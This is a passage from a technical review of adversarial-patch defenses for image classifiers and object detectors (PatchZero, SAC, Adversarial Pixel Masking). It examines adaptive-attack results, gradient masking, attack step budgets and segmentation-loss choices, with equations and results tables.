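Some of the attacks were also limited to smaller pixel changes than the usual definition of a patch allows. Xu and colleagues set the perturbation strength to 0.3 for AutoPGD on the two image-classification datasets and for PGD on PASCAL VOC. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, these attacks could move each value by at most 0.3 from the original image, a limit that an attacker with a printed patch doesn't have.

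Xu and colleagues suggest that the adaptive attack does more damage on ImageNet than on RESISC-45 because ImageNet's images are more varied. That is plausible, but the two tests also differ in the classifier, the patch size and the number of classes. With 1,000 classes instead of 45, a small leak may be more likely to change the prediction to a similar class.

The video scores are less precise because they come from only 202 clips, where one percentage point is about two clips. PatchZero scores slightly higher with 10% patches than with 5% patches, but the difference is two clips under PGD and six under AutoPGD.

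Xu and colleagues' image results do not support their claim that PatchZero's lead over other defenses is even larger under adaptive attack. On RESISC-45, a classifier they trained adversarially, without a segmenter, kept 71.8% accuracy under PGD. PatchZero beat it by 15.7 points under the downstream-only attack but by 9.4 under the adaptive one. The comparison is reasonably fair, since an attack on the adversarially trained classifier already targets the whole defense.

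On ImageNet, PatchZero's adaptive score of 55.46% is below the 64.30% of PatchCleanser, a certified defense that tries many masks and compares the classifier's predictions. However, PatchCleanser needs to know the patch size in advance, and its score looks better by comparison because it was tested against a downstream-only attack.

### How a one-point fall in recall can matter

The segmenter's own scores on RESISC-45 hardly change under adaptive attack. Using AutoPGD patches, Xu and colleagues measured its recall (the share of patch pixels it marks) at 99.8% under the downstream-only attack and 98.8% under the adaptive one. But the classifier's accuracy fell from 85.0% to 76.4%.

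A RESISC-45 image is 256 by 256 pixels, so a patch that covers 9% of it has about 5,900 pixels. On average, the segmenter misses 12 of them at 99.8% recall and 71 at 98.8%, about six times as many. Overall pixel accuracy falls only from 99.9% to 99.8%, because most of the image is clean.

The segmenter may have missed a few patches entirely, which the average would not show, but these cannot explain most of the lost accuracy. Even if every missed pixel belonged to such a patch, the segmenter would have missed only 1.2% of the patches, which could lower the classifier's accuracy by about 1.2 points, and accuracy fell by 8.6. More false masking is also an unlikely cause, since 99.1% of marked pixels belonged to a patch under both attacks. Most of the loss must therefore come from patches that the segmenter masked only in part.

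Those leaks were probably spread unevenly across images. If all the additional missed pixels had been in 8.6% of the images, each of those images would have leaked nearly 700 pixels, or a strip nine pixels wide along one side of the patch. The leaked pixels may also do more harm under an adaptive attack. A downstream-only attacker optimizes the patch as a whole, so a fragment may have little effect alone. An adaptive attacker optimizes with the mask in place, so the direct route in the gradient strengthens the pixels that get through.

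Xu and colleagues also noticed that uncovered pixels, especially at the border, can affect accuracy. They do not say whether they measured recall before or after dilation. Dilating an exact mask by one pixel would add about 310 clean pixels and reduce the share of marked pixels that are correct to about 95%. The reported 99.1% suggests that they measured before dilation, unless the undilated masks were consistently a little too small. If they did measure before dilation, fewer than 71 patch pixels per image reached the classifier on average.

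### Missed patches and other failures

PatchZero's segmenter sometimes misses a patch completely, as in one example from Xu and colleagues where the patch has a texture similar to its background. Since PatchZero relies on patches looking unlike natural images, making a patch blend in is the natural way to defeat it. SAC's completion would not help here, because it needs at least part of the patch to be detected.

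In a second example, leaked pixels lead the video classifier to confuse tai chi with playing with a yo-yo. In a third, the patch covers the main object, so even a correct mask leaves too little of the scene to distinguish blow-drying hair from a haircut. The true-mask column includes this kind of loss. On PASCAL VOC, masking the patch perfectly still leaves mAP 7.6 points below the clean score.

Unfamiliar patch shapes seem to cause less trouble. Xu and colleagues trained one version only on square patches and tested it on Dynamic APRICOT, a dataset with diamond, octagonal and rectangular patches. The attack reduced the undefended detector's mAP from 27.33% to zero, while PatchZero kept it at 20.67%. They do not state whether this attack was adaptive.

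### What stage 2 may cost against simpler attacks

Training on adaptive patches could make the segmenter worse at finding ordinary ones. Xu and colleagues do not test this directly, but two of their ImageNet experiments allow a rough comparison. In one, they trained separate segmenters on PGD, AutoPGD and Carlini-Wagner patches, all made with downstream-only attacks, and tested each segmenter on all three. In the other, which produced the main ImageNet results, they used segmenters trained on adaptive patches. The table shows accuracy in percent when the test attacks are downstream-only.

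| Training patches | PGD test | AutoPGD test | Carlini-Wagner test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downstream-only PGD | 81.07 | 80.18 | 71.67 |
| Downstream-only AutoPGD | 81.07 | 81.13 | 66.97 |
| Downstream-only Carlini-Wagner | 80.71 | 80.72 | 77.41 |
| Adaptive (both stages) | 75.60 | 76.80 | 74.24 |

Compared with the segmenter trained on the matching attack, the adaptively trained one scores 5.5 points lower under PGD, 4.3 under AutoPGD and 3.2 under Carlini-Wagner. This suggests that stage 2 lowers performance against downstream-only attacks by about 3 to 5 points. However, the numbers come from two experiments that were not designed for this comparison, and the segmenters may differ in other ways, such as training length.

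The Carlini-Wagner column can also be read in stage 2's favor. Xu and colleagues describe their two-stage training as using PGD and AutoPGD patches. If it included no Carlini-Wagner patches, the adaptively trained segmenter should be compared with the two downstream-only segmenters that were also trained without them, and it beats those by 2.6 and 7.3 points. Stage 2 may therefore reduce accuracy on the kinds of patches used in training but improve it on other kinds.

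A small discrepancy in PatchZero's clean ImageNet accuracy adds to the uncertainty. The accuracy is 81.47% in the row for downstream-only attacks and 81.48% in the row for adaptive attacks. A single segmenter should give the same clean score in both rows, so the rows may come from different segmenters. If the downstream-only row comes from a segmenter without stage 2, the comparison doesn't measure any loss in performance from that stage.

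The experiment with separate segmenters shows more firmly that Carlini-Wagner patches are the best training material, although they do the least damage to the undefended classifier. They are also the hardest to segment. A segmenter trained on them comes within half a point of the segmenters trained specifically for PGD and AutoPGD on those attacks, while those specialists do much worse on Carlini-Wagner patches. Xu and colleagues think this is because Carlini-Wagner patches are subtler, and a segmenter that can find subtle patches can also find obvious ones. This favors SAC's choice to search for patches that are hard to segment, whether or not they do much damage. It also makes the missing adaptive Carlini-Wagner result on ImageNet unfortunate.

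### No separate test of the two stages

Xu and colleagues claim that the two-stage scheme greatly speeds up training and makes the segmenter more robust to adaptive attacks. Neither their preprint nor the published version contains an ablation that isolates either effect. They report no training times, which they would need to compare the scheme's speed with that of training on adaptive patches from the start. To show the gain in robustness, they would need to run an adaptive attack on a segmenter trained only through stage 1.

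The two versions also differ in what they say about the stability of the training. The preprint reports only that training converges. In the published version, Xu and colleagues credit the two-stage training for the segmenter's robustness to the changing patches, but they add no experiment to support this. The argument about misleading gradients makes a warm start sensible, but a segmenter that starts untrained might also recover from a slow start and end up just as good.

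SAC and *RADAP* provide better indirect evidence for the value of stage 2. SAC's segmenter gave little protection against adaptive attacks on COCO until Liu and colleagues added self-adversarial training. *RADAP*'s segmenter, used alone, found patches that targeted only the downstream model but was vulnerable to adaptive ones. PatchZero would probably have the same weakness after stage 1. How much of it stage 2 removes is unknown, because *PatchZero* reports no stage 1 score to compare with its adaptive-attack scores.

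## Adversarial Pixel Masking: learning the mask without mask labels

Adversarial Pixel Masking (APM) does not use the mask labels that SAC and PatchZero rely on. Chiang and colleagues train the segmenter to produce whatever mask keeps the object detector working under attack.

### The objective and the training loop

The segmenter, which Chiang and colleagues call MaskNet, is a U-Net with weights $\xi$. Its last layer applies the logistic function, so the mask $m_\xi$ has a value between 0 and 1 at every pixel. In this mask 1 means keep and 0 means remove, the reverse of the patch masks described so far. The pipeline multiplies the image by the mask and passes the result to a pre-trained detector $f$ with weights $\theta$. If $x'$ is the image with the patches in place, the training objective is

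$$\min_{\xi}\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\Bigl[\max_{p\in T}\ \mathcal L\bigl(f(x'\odot m_\xi(x');\theta),\,y\bigr)\Bigr],\qquad x'=x+p.$$

The set $T$ fixes how many patches the attacker may use, how large they are and where they go. In the basic version, $\theta$ never changes.

Each training step places new patches on an image and runs $N$ steps of PGD on them, backpropagating through both the detector and the segmenter. It then holds the patches fixed and updates $\xi$ once to lower the detector's loss on the true boxes and classes. Chiang and colleagues set $N$ to 10 on COCO and to 30 on INRIA, a set of 614 training and 288 test photographs with labelled people. They put one 80-by-80 patch at a random position in each COCO image and a patch on every person in the INRIA images.

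SAC's loss has a separate term for clean images, but APM's objective and published algorithm do not. Chiang and colleagues argue that the segmenter will learn to let clean pixels through because masking them hurts the detector. Most pixels in an attacked image are indeed clean, and on COCO the segmenter masked nothing when there was no patch.

### What the training attack lowers

In practice, the attack does not maximize the loss $\mathcal L$ itself. It uses a simpler quantity, which Chiang and colleagues define for YOLO, their main detector. YOLO divides the image into grid cells and tries several box templates, called anchors, in each cell. For anchor $a$ in cell $j$, it outputs an objectness score $o_{j,a}$, which rates how likely the box is to hold any object, and a score $s_{j,a,k}$ for each class $k$. The attack solves

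$$\min_{p\in T}\ \sum_{j,a,k} o_{j,a}\,s_{j,a,k}+\lambda R(p),$$

where $R$ is an optional penalty, for example on patches that are not smooth. A box with objectness 0.9 and a "person" score of 0.8 contributes 0.72. If the patch pushes objectness down to 0.1, the contribution falls to 0.08, even though the class score has not moved. The attack can work on whichever factor gives way more easily.

Minimizing this sum makes objects disappear. Chiang and colleagues also expect it to prepare the segmenter for attacks that create false objects or change objects' labels, but this is doubtful. A patch that created a high-confidence false object would raise the sum, so the search moves away from such patches. The main experiments test only disappearance.

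### What the segmenter learns from the detector's loss

Let $g_k$ again be the derivative of the loss with respect to value $k$ of the image that the detector receives. The derivative with respect to the mask at one pixel is the sum of $g_k x'_k$ over that pixel's three color values. The segmenter therefore learns to darken a pixel only if darkening it would lower the detector's loss. Unlike in SAC and PatchZero, training weights each mistake in the mask by how much it harms detection. A patch that copies the scenery behind it is a problem for SAC's training, but it doesn't change the detector's loss, so APM's segmenter has nothing to correct.

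A mask can be smaller than the patch if it only has to stop the damage. Chiang and colleagues printed a patch that fooled the undefended YOLO and photographed people holding it. APM worked in most of the cases they tried, though they give no count, and sometimes it masked only the critical parts of the patch. Partial masking is enough against a patch whose design is already fixed, but an adaptive attacker can redesign the patch so that the uncovered part does the damage. The safest response during training is therefore to cover the whole patch, as the masks on COCO do.

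APM needs no mask labels, but unlike SAC's self-adversarial stage, it needs object labels and a detector in the training loop. The quality of the training signal also depends on the detector. With a weaker one, RetinaNet, the segmenter often left every pixel unmasked. Liu and colleagues moved their trained segmenter to a new detector without changing it, but Chiang and colleagues report no such test. Their term "detector-agnostic" means that the training method works with different detectors, which is a weaker claim than saying that one trained segmenter protects them all.

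A less obvious risk is that the mask may not mark patches, because the objective does not require it to. A soft mask can darken any part of the picture by any amount, and training rewards any shading that makes the labelled objects easier to detect.

### A mask without a threshold

With no threshold in the pipeline, the attacker can compute the gradient exactly. For a patch value $x'_i$ it is

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial x'_i}=m_i\,g_i+\sum_k g_k\,x'_k\,\frac{\partial m_k}{\partial x'_i},$$

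where $m_i$ is the mask at that value's pixel. These are the same two routes as in PatchZero, but neither needs a surrogate. The direct route narrows as the mask approaches 0 and never closes completely. The route through the segmenter can become very faint, because the slope of the logistic function is $m(1-m)$, or about 0.001 when $m$ is 0.001. Under PGD, even a faint gradient moves the patch by a full step unless rounding turns it into zero.

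The soft mask may also explain why Chiang and colleagues can train APM's segmenter from scratch on adaptive patches, without the warm start that Xu and colleagues use to avoid misleading gradients. An untrained logistic layer will often output values near 0.5 everywhere, which only dims the picture. The patch still reaches the detector, so the attack can still be optimized against the detector.

A soft mask has the disadvantage of leaving a residue. At a mask value of 0.05, the patch keeps 5% of its brightness, so its pixels can still vary by about 13 levels on the usual scale of 255. Changes that small can matter when they cover the whole image. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) cut an ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 78.4% to 27.2% by changing each pixel by at most 4 levels. The residue is confined to the patch, so it should do far less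 harm. A hard threshold would remove it altogether.

### Whether APM is gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a defense makes gradients useless to an attacker but leaves the underlying weakness in place. A network placed in front of a detector is easily suspected of this, and Chiang and colleagues concede that APM looks similar. They reply that the fixed weights $\theta$ leave the detector's weakness exposed throughout training. The training attack has access to both $\theta$ and $\xi$, so the segmenter has to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the system, which it does by removing the patch.

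This shows that APM does not depend on secrecy. It would also show that a low training loss means robustness if PGD always found the worst patch, but ten or thirty steps don't guarantee that. The segmenter can lower its loss either by removing patches or by making PGD's search for them fail, and the objective doesn't distinguish between the two.

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) documented the second outcome in image classifiers trained against a single-step gradient attack. As in APM, the attack always used the current weights. One classifier made errors on 26.6% of images when the attacker computed the step on the classifier itself, but on 35.6% when the step was computed on an undefended model and transferred. The attack was weaker with full knowledge of the defense, which means that the classifier's gradients were pointing the wrong way. A search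 with many steps depends less on any one gradient, and the paper names stronger training attacks as one remedy. APM is therefore less exposed to this failure than those classifiers were, but access to the current weights does not rule it out.

Chiang and colleagues ran their own transfer test on INRIA, using patches made on RetinaNet. APM in front of YOLO scored between 91.0 and 91.3, higher than under any direct attack, so there is no sign of misleading gradients. But the test is weak because the patches did little even without a defense, reducing YOLO's score only from 87.4 to between 81.6 and 83.5. Patches optimized against the undefended YOLO, or against a second segmenter trained separately, would be more informative.

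The masks are better evidence because, on COCO, they cover the patch completely whether the attack runs for 10, 20 or 30 steps, as expected if the patch is really being removed. This evidence is limited to patches that the search found. The argument about exposed weaknesses also assumes that $\theta$ stays fixed, but it does not in the version that produced APM's best INRIA scores.

### Features before and after masking

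Chiang and colleagues attribute APM's success to its effect on the features that YOLO extracts from an image. A patch changes these features, and masking should bring them back towards those of the clean image. On COCO, they measured an average Euclidean distance from the clean features of 1.381 for attacked images and 0.286 after masking, a reduction of 79%.

That fits the explanation, though any defense that removed most of the patch would probably produce a similar drop. The remaining 0.286 is hard to interpret without a reference value. Even a perfect mask would leave some distance, because the patch hides part of the scene and the mask puts a dark area in its place. Measuring the distance with the true mask would have shown how much of the 0.286 is unavoidable. Distance is also an imperfect measure of damage, since a small change in the right direction can still flip a detection.

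### Freeing the detector's weights

On INRIA, Chiang and colleagues also trained the detector, because the dataset is small and they wanted the attacked images to reduce overfitting by serving as extra training data. They first fine-tuned YOLO on INRIA, then trained the segmenter with the detector's weights fixed until the segmenter converged, and finally trained both networks together. Without the phase with fixed detector weights, the random masks of an untrained segmenter could ruin the detector. They also found that the second phase made the masks clearer.

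The table gives mAP with fixed and free detector weights. The noise column is for patches filled with random pixels, which nobody has optimized.

| Dataset and version | Clean | Noise patches | 10-step attack | 30-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, undefended | 52.3 | 48.1 | 34.7 | 26.1 |
| COCO, APM, fixed weights | 52.0 | 48.5 | 47.4 | 46.8 |
| COCO, APM, free weights | 51.1 | 48.8 | 47.9 | 47.2 |
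| INRIA, undefended | 87.4 | 84.9 | 6.0 | 0.5 |
| INRIA, APM, fixed weights | 83.0 | 84.7 | 83.7 | 82.0 |
| INRIA, APM, free weights | 87.8 | 92.2 | 90.1 | 89.4 |

On COCO, the choice makes little difference. Free weights lower the score on clean images by 0.9 points and raise it under attack by about half a point. On INRIA, they raise the clean score by 4.8 points and the score under the 30-step attack by 7.4. Chiang and colleagues attribute the improvement to data augmentation. That could explain the clean gain, but the scores with patches rose by more than the clean score, and with free weights they are all higher than it.

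### When a patch helps the detector

A patch hides part of a person, so it should make that person harder to detect. Noise patches lower the undefended YOLO's score by 2.5 points, but with APM and free weights they raise it to 4.4 points above the clean score. Kurakin and colleagues would never expect accuracy to exceed the clean level under an attack that works as intended, since this would mean that the adversary was helping.

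One classifier did better on attacked images than on clean ones because a one-step attack that used the true label left a recognizable trace of that label in the pixels. The effect disappeared with iterative attacks. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the same effect in attacks that don't use true labels, and treats it as a natural result of training on one-step attacks. Neither explanation fits the INRIA result, because random noise contains no trace of a label or a gradient.

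Each noise patch sits in the middle of a person and is 80% as wide as that person. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019) likewise attached its patches at a fixed position relative to each person's box, which makes sense for an attack in which people wear the patch. In training, however, the network can use this placement to locate people. For someone standing upright, it can infer the center and width of the box from the patch, and only the height is missing. If a predicted box has the right center and width, its intersection over union with the true box is the smaller height divided by the larger, so a height guess within a factor of two is enough to reach 0.5.

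Chiang and colleagues suspect this in a rival defense, a YOLO detector that they trained adversarially without a segmenter. It scored higher with noise patches (95.4) than on clean images (88.9). They argue that APM does not do the same, because a masked patch contains only zeros and so activates no neurons in the detector.

Research on masked images contradicts this. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, found strong activations along the edge of a region filled with zeros, probably because edge-detecting filters respond to the sudden change. A hole can also affect the final prediction. When Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out random squares in ImageNet photographs, a standard classifier began to predict mazes, crossword puzzles and cartons. Balasubramanian and Feizi also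 showed that the outline of a hole can identify the removed object, such as a pair of sunglasses.

Those classifiers had not been trained to use holes. When Jain and colleagues retrained their classifier with half of each image blacked out at random, its predictions became much more stable. Random holes carry no information, so a network does best to ignore them. If every hole in the training set lies on a person, the same kind of training should teach the network to use the holes.

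Other scores also support this interpretation. In a separate experiment with both smooth and noisy training patches, APM scored 91.5 on INRIA with noise patches and 82.9 on clean images. The gap was wider with RetinaNet, at 80.8 against 66.4, although noise patches lowered the undefended RetinaNet's score from 71.1 to 57.9. Since the segmenter often missed patches in that case, the useful cue may have been the patch itself rather than the hole left by masking it. On COCO, where patches are placed at random, no version scores higher with noise patches than without them. This is a helpful control, though COCO differs from INRIA in many other ways.

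In the INRIA row for fixed weights, the noise score is also above the clean one, 84.7 against 83.0, but the detector cannot have learned anything about holes because its weights are fixed. Its noise score almost equals the undefended 84.9, while its clean score is 4.4 points below the undefended one. The segmenter was trained on images in which everyone wears a patch, so it probably masks something it should not when nobody does. It could also have learned shading that helps the detector, but then the noise score would probably exceed 84.9.

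Chiang and colleagues also moved the patches to the bottom of each person's box, and the score under a 50-step attack fell from 88.6 to 81.7. The detector could have been relying on the patch's position, or the segmenter could have been less accurate on patches in unfamiliar positions. Their supplement lists a clean score of 81.8 alongside the result for the moved patches, which suggests some of the drop may come from a different training run.

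The fixed-weight scores are therefore safer for judging the masks on INRIA. They still show a very large benefit, with 82.0 under the 30-step attack compared with 0.5 without a defense. The free-weight scores mix the quality of the masks with whatever the detector gains from knowing where the patches are. A simple experiment could separate the two by putting noise patches on walls, cars and empty pavement and counting how many people the detector reports there. If the detector mistakes patches for people, an attacker could also use them to flood it with false detections.

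## Attacks longer or stronger than the training attack

Self-adversarial training can only prepare a segmenter for patches that the training attack finds, and a real attacker can search harder. They can run more steps, or start the search from several different patches and keep the most harmful result. They can also maximize a better loss, or pursue a goal that the defender did not train for. The papers on SAC, PatchZero and APM test these possibilities very unevenly.

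### More steps against APM

Chiang and colleagues varied the number of attack steps most thoroughly. On INRIA, they trained APM against 30-step attacks, with free detector weights, and tested it against attacks of up to 100 steps. For comparison, they trained the YOLO detector on the same kind of attack without a segmenter. The table gives mAP by number of test steps.

| Defense | 10 steps | 30 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
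|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarially trained detector | 90.1 | 77.8 | 67.8 | 48.6 |
| APM | 90.1 | 89.4 | 88.6 | 88.3 |

The two defenses perform equally well at 10 steps. By 100 steps, the adversarially trained detector has lost 41.5 points, while APM has lost only 1.8. Both detectors may use patches as a cue for locating people, so the change in scores along each row is more informative than the scores themselves.

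APM's scores on COCO are similarly flat. After training against a 10-step attack, it scored 47.4, 46.8 and 46.8 against attacks of 10, 20 and 30 steps, while the adversarially trained detector fell from 45.4 to 41.9. But 30 steps is a short test on COCO. The undefended detector's score still fell from 29.1 to 26.1 between 20 and 30 steps, so the attack had not reached full strength even without a defense.

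Chiang and colleagues trained APM on INRIA with longer attacks of 50 and 80 steps, and extended the test attack to 300 steps.

| Defense and training steps | Clean | 50 steps | 100 steps | 200 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APM, 30 | 87.8 | 88.6 | 88.3 | – | – |
| APM, 50 | 83.3 | 87.4 | 85.0 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| APM, 80 | 83.0 | 86.2 | 86.1 | 84.2 | 82.9 |
| Adversarially trained detector, 50 | 82.3 | 97.4 | 73.7 | 65.0 | 56.8 |
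| Adversarially trained detector, 80 | 84.0 | 97.6 | 97.6 | 67.2 | 68.3 |

Against a 100-step test attack, APM does best with the shortest training attack. The versions with longer training attacks also score more than 4 points lower on clean images, so something besides robustness changed between the runs. Still, there is no sign that a 30-step training attack was too short for APM with this detector.

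Testing with short attacks can overstate the robustness of the adversarially trained detector. When trained against a 50-step attack, it scores 97.4 against a 50-step test attack, 10 points above APM and 15 above its own clean score. Its score falls by 24 points when the test attack is extended to 100 steps. When it is trained against an 80-step attack, the drop comes later, between 100 and 200 test steps. The detector's robustness seems to extend only a little beyond the length of the training attack.

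In the last row, the score rises from 67.2 at 200 steps to 68.3 at 300, even though a longer attack should never do worse, because it can keep the best patch from the first 200 steps. Differences of about a point may therefore be noise, or the attack may keep its last patch instead of its best one. So it is hard to tell whether APM's fall from 84.2 to 82.9 over the same interval is a slow decline or chance.

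### The RetinaNet failure

APM's curve is not flat with a different detector. When Chiang and colleagues repeated the INRIA experiment with RetinaNet, APM scored 63.0, 41.7, 32.1 and 19.7 at 10, 30, 50 and 100 steps. These scores are still far better than those of the undefended RetinaNet, which scored 6.5 at 10 steps and 0.7 at 100. But at 30 steps, the length of the training attack, APM had already lost almost 25 points from its clean score of 66.4, so the training fell short even against attacks of the length it used.

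Chiang and colleagues attribute the failures to the detector. Their pre-trained RetinaNet scored only 71.1 on clean images, compared with 87.4 for YOLO. If the detector misses people even after the patch is gone, much of the loss that trains the segmenter is unrelated to the patch, and masking cannot reduce it. A mask that lets every pixel through at least gives a weak detector as much information as possible, and the segmenter tended to output such masks in the failed cases.

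The shape of the curve fits this account. With an all-pass mask and free detector weights, APM is an adversarially trained detector, and the YOLO version of that defense also lost accuracy steadily as the attack grew longer. But detector errors can't be the whole explanation. YOLO scored only 52.3 on clean COCO images, so its own mistakes must have contributed a lot to the loss there too, yet APM still learned to mask the patch. Scores on COCO's 80 classes and INRIA's single class are not directly comparable, but the COCO result shows that APM can learn to mask the patch without a high clean score.

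The RetinaNet attack also minimized a different quantity, the sum of class scores without objectness. Testing the YOLO-trained segmenter in front of RetinaNet would have helped to show whether the training signal was bad or RetinaNet is just easier to attack.

### How far each attack can move a pixel

The number of steps in an attack is hard to interpret without the step size. Their product is the farthest a pixel value could move if every step went in the same direction, and comparing it with the largest allowed change gives a rough measure of the attack's budget. The table assumes pixel values from 0 to 1.

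| Attack | Steps | Step size | Farthest travel | Allowed change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, training and main tests | 200 | 0.01 | 2 | 1 |
| PatchZero, PGD on ImageNet and RESISC-45 | 100 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| PatchZero, PGD on PASCAL VOC | 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.3 |
| PatchZero, PGD on UCF101 | 20 | 0.2 | 4 | 1 |
| APM, training on COCO | 10 | not stated | – | full range |
| APM, training on INRIA | 30, 50 or 80 | not stated | – | full range |

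Liu and colleagues used the same budget in training and testing, so they never tested SAC against a longer attack. Xu and colleagues do not state how many steps PatchZero's training attack takes, and they test with at most 100. Only the APM experiments clearly exceed the training budget, but without a step size one can't tell how much the attack could change those patches.

PatchZero's PGD attack on ImageNet can turn a black pixel white only if all 100 steps brighten it. On PASCAL VOC, the attack has more than enough steps to reach the limit of the allowed change, but each step covers a third of that change, so a pixel that starts at its original value can take only about seven values.

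The budgets also put one of SAC's competitors at a disadvantage. Liu and colleagues adversarially trained Faster R-CNN with 30 steps of 0.067, then tested it with 200 steps of 0.01. Both attacks have a travel of 2, but the test attack was longer and finer than the one the detector had trained on. SAC did not face this mismatch, which may have widened its lead, given how quickly the adversarially trained YOLO deteriorated under longer attacks.

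### What a flat curve can hide

A score can stop falling either because no patch would do more harm or because the search cannot find one that would. The search failed in this way against local gradient smoothing (LGS), a fixed filter that smooths regions with abrupt changes in brightness. In Chiang and colleagues' COCO tests of APM, LGS scored 44.4, 44.1 and 44.0 at 10, 20 and 30 steps, an even flatter curve than APM's. The attack on LGS used unfiltered images, so extra steps could not adapt the patch to the filter. When Liu and colleagues attacked LGS through an approximate gradient in their own COCO set-up, mAP dropped from 35.2% to 15.9%, close to the undefended 14.4%.

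APM's attack uses the segmenter's gradients, and its success against the RetinaNet version shows that the procedure works in principle. But that version's all-pass mask lets the patch reach the detector directly, so the result does not show that the attack could get past a working mask.

Comparing results at different perturbation limits can reveal a weak attack without running a new one. Any patch that changes each pixel value by at most 0.3 is also available to an attacker who may change it by up to 1, so the wider limit should never lead to a weaker attack. In Xu and colleagues' tests on RESISC-45, PatchZero kept 81.2% accuracy against adaptive PGD with a limit of 1, but only 76.4% against adaptive AutoPGD with a limit of 0.3. The PGD search therefore missed patches that would have lowered accuracy by almost 5 more points. On the undefended ImageNet classifier, AutoPGD with the narrower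 limit also lowered accuracy more than PGD with the wider one.

SAC may fail the same check. Liu and colleagues trained it at the full range and then tested it on xView with smaller limits $\epsilon$, using 200 steps of size $\epsilon/200$. They report that SAC performs worse as $\epsilon$ shrinks, because the patches become imperceptible, but that it still helps considerably. If this means a lower mAP, the full-range attack fails to find faint patches within its limits, and SAC's main scores are too high. The training attack presumably misses them too. Liu and colleagues suggest training with a smaller $\epsilon$ to protect against such patches.

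In *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, Croce, Singh and Hein (2023) attacked semantic segmentation networks, which assign each pixel a class such as road, car or person. Their whole-image attacks sometimes stalled whichever loss function they used. Raising the limit on how much each pixel could change eventually reduced accuracy to zero, so the gradients were still useful and the problem was in the search. They therefore started the attack at twice the real limit, continued at 1.5 times the limit and finished at the limit itself. With 300 steps in total, this worked better in almost every case than one 300-step run at the real limit or three restarts of 100 steps each.

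That method doesn't carry over directly to patches, because a full-range attack has no larger pixel limit to start from. An attacker could start with a larger patch and shrink it, but a perfect segmenter would remove a patch of any size, so a score that stays high as the patch grows doesn't necessarily mean that the attack is stuck. Another option is to start from the original pixels, which the segmenter should not mark, and gradually change them to harm the detector. If the search starts undetected and still can't harm the detector without the segmenter marking the patch, that would be better evidence of robustness than the failure of a search that starts with conspicuous noise. None of the three papers describes such a test.

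The reported tests also don't include restarts. Liu and colleagues ran three rounds with different random patch locations but reported the average, whereas an attacker would keep the best result for each image. If each run succeeded independently on 20% of images, the average success rate would be 20%, but at least one of the three runs would succeed on $1-0.8^3$, or about 49%, of images.

Taking the worst run for each image is not straightforward with mAP, because mAP ranks boxes from all images together. Croce and colleagues face the same difficulty with mean intersection over union (mIoU), a segmentation score that pools pixels from the whole test set. They start with the results of the attack that gives the lowest overall mIoU, then go through the images and substitute another attack's result wherever this lowers the overall mIoU. They repeat this until no substitution lowers it further.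 The same procedure would work for mAP.

Liu and colleagues also ran adaptive versions of DPatch and MIM, each for 200 steps, and SAC kept more than 40% mAP on COCO and 21% on xView. This makes it less likely that PGD's update rule was the problem. However, these attacks also need gradients through SAC's thresholds, so they may miss the same weaknesses as PGD. One of the alternative gradients that Liu and colleagues tried for shape completion used a smooth approximation in both the forward and backward passes, which Athalye and colleagues had found to weaken attacks. It did worse than the straight-through version.

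### The wrong errors in SAC's training attack

SAC's training attack maximizes the segmenter's total pixel error, which is only loosely related to what an attacker wants. A 500 by 500 image with a 100 by 100 patch has 10,000 patch pixels and 240,000 clean ones. A clean pixel given a patch probability of 0.9 adds as much to the loss as a patch pixel given 0.1. Suppose one patch is fully masked but causes 2,000 such false alarms in an empty sky, and another causes no false alarms but has 1,000 of its own pixels left unmasked. Other things being equal, the first patch produces the higher loss, but an attacker would prefer the second because masking some sky barely affects the detector.

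False alarms can do damage when they fall on objects, so training against them is useful. But nothing in the training attack directs it toward the few visible pixels that harm the detector most. On RESISC-45, PatchZero's segmenter missed an average of only about 71 patch pixels per attacked image, yet the adaptive attack lowered the classifier's accuracy.

Even inside the patch, the cross-entropy loss also gives more weight to pixels the mask already misses. If the segmenter gives a patch pixel probability $p$, the gradient of the loss with respect to that pixel's logit has magnitude $1-p$. With a mask threshold of 0.5, an uncovered pixel at 0.1 therefore has nine times as much influence on the next step as a covered pixel at 0.9. Lowering a pixel from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the loss by 2.3 without changing the mask, while lowering one from 0.6 to 0.4 uncovers it but raises the loss by only 0.4.

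This problem is well known in semantic segmentation. Croce and colleagues prove that for $K$ classes, with $p_y$ the probability of the correct class and $u$ the network's outputs for one pixel,

$$\frac{K}{K-1}(1-p_y)^2\le\|\nabla_u\mathcal L_{\mathrm{CE}}\|_2^2\le(1-p_y)^2+(1-p_y).$$

Both bounds grow as the prediction gets worse, so the most badly misclassified pixels dominate the attack. With two classes, as in patch masks, the gradient's squared length equals the lower bound, $2(1-p_y)^2$, so the argument applies fully.

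### What better attacks did to semantic segmentation

*SegPGD* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) addresses the problem by giving correctly classified pixels more weight. At step $t$ of $T$, the attack multiplies the loss on correct pixels by $1-\lambda$ and the loss on misclassified pixels by $\lambda$, with $\lambda=(t-1)/2T$. It starts by ignoring the misclassified pixels and ends by treating both groups almost equally. Ignoring the misclassified pixels throughout does not work well, because some of them become correct again.

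The table shows mIoU in percent for PSPNet, the architecture that PatchZero also uses, under ordinary PGD attacks of 10 to 100 steps. The training data was street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset.

| Training attack | 10 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 3 steps | 28.79 | 17.3 | 9.29 | 3.95 |
| SegPGD, 3 steps | 33.52 | 25.23 | 19.22 | 13.04 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 26.00 | 24.75 | 23.86 | 22.8 |
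| SegPGD, 7 steps | 27.13 | 25.56 | 24.29 | 23.13 |

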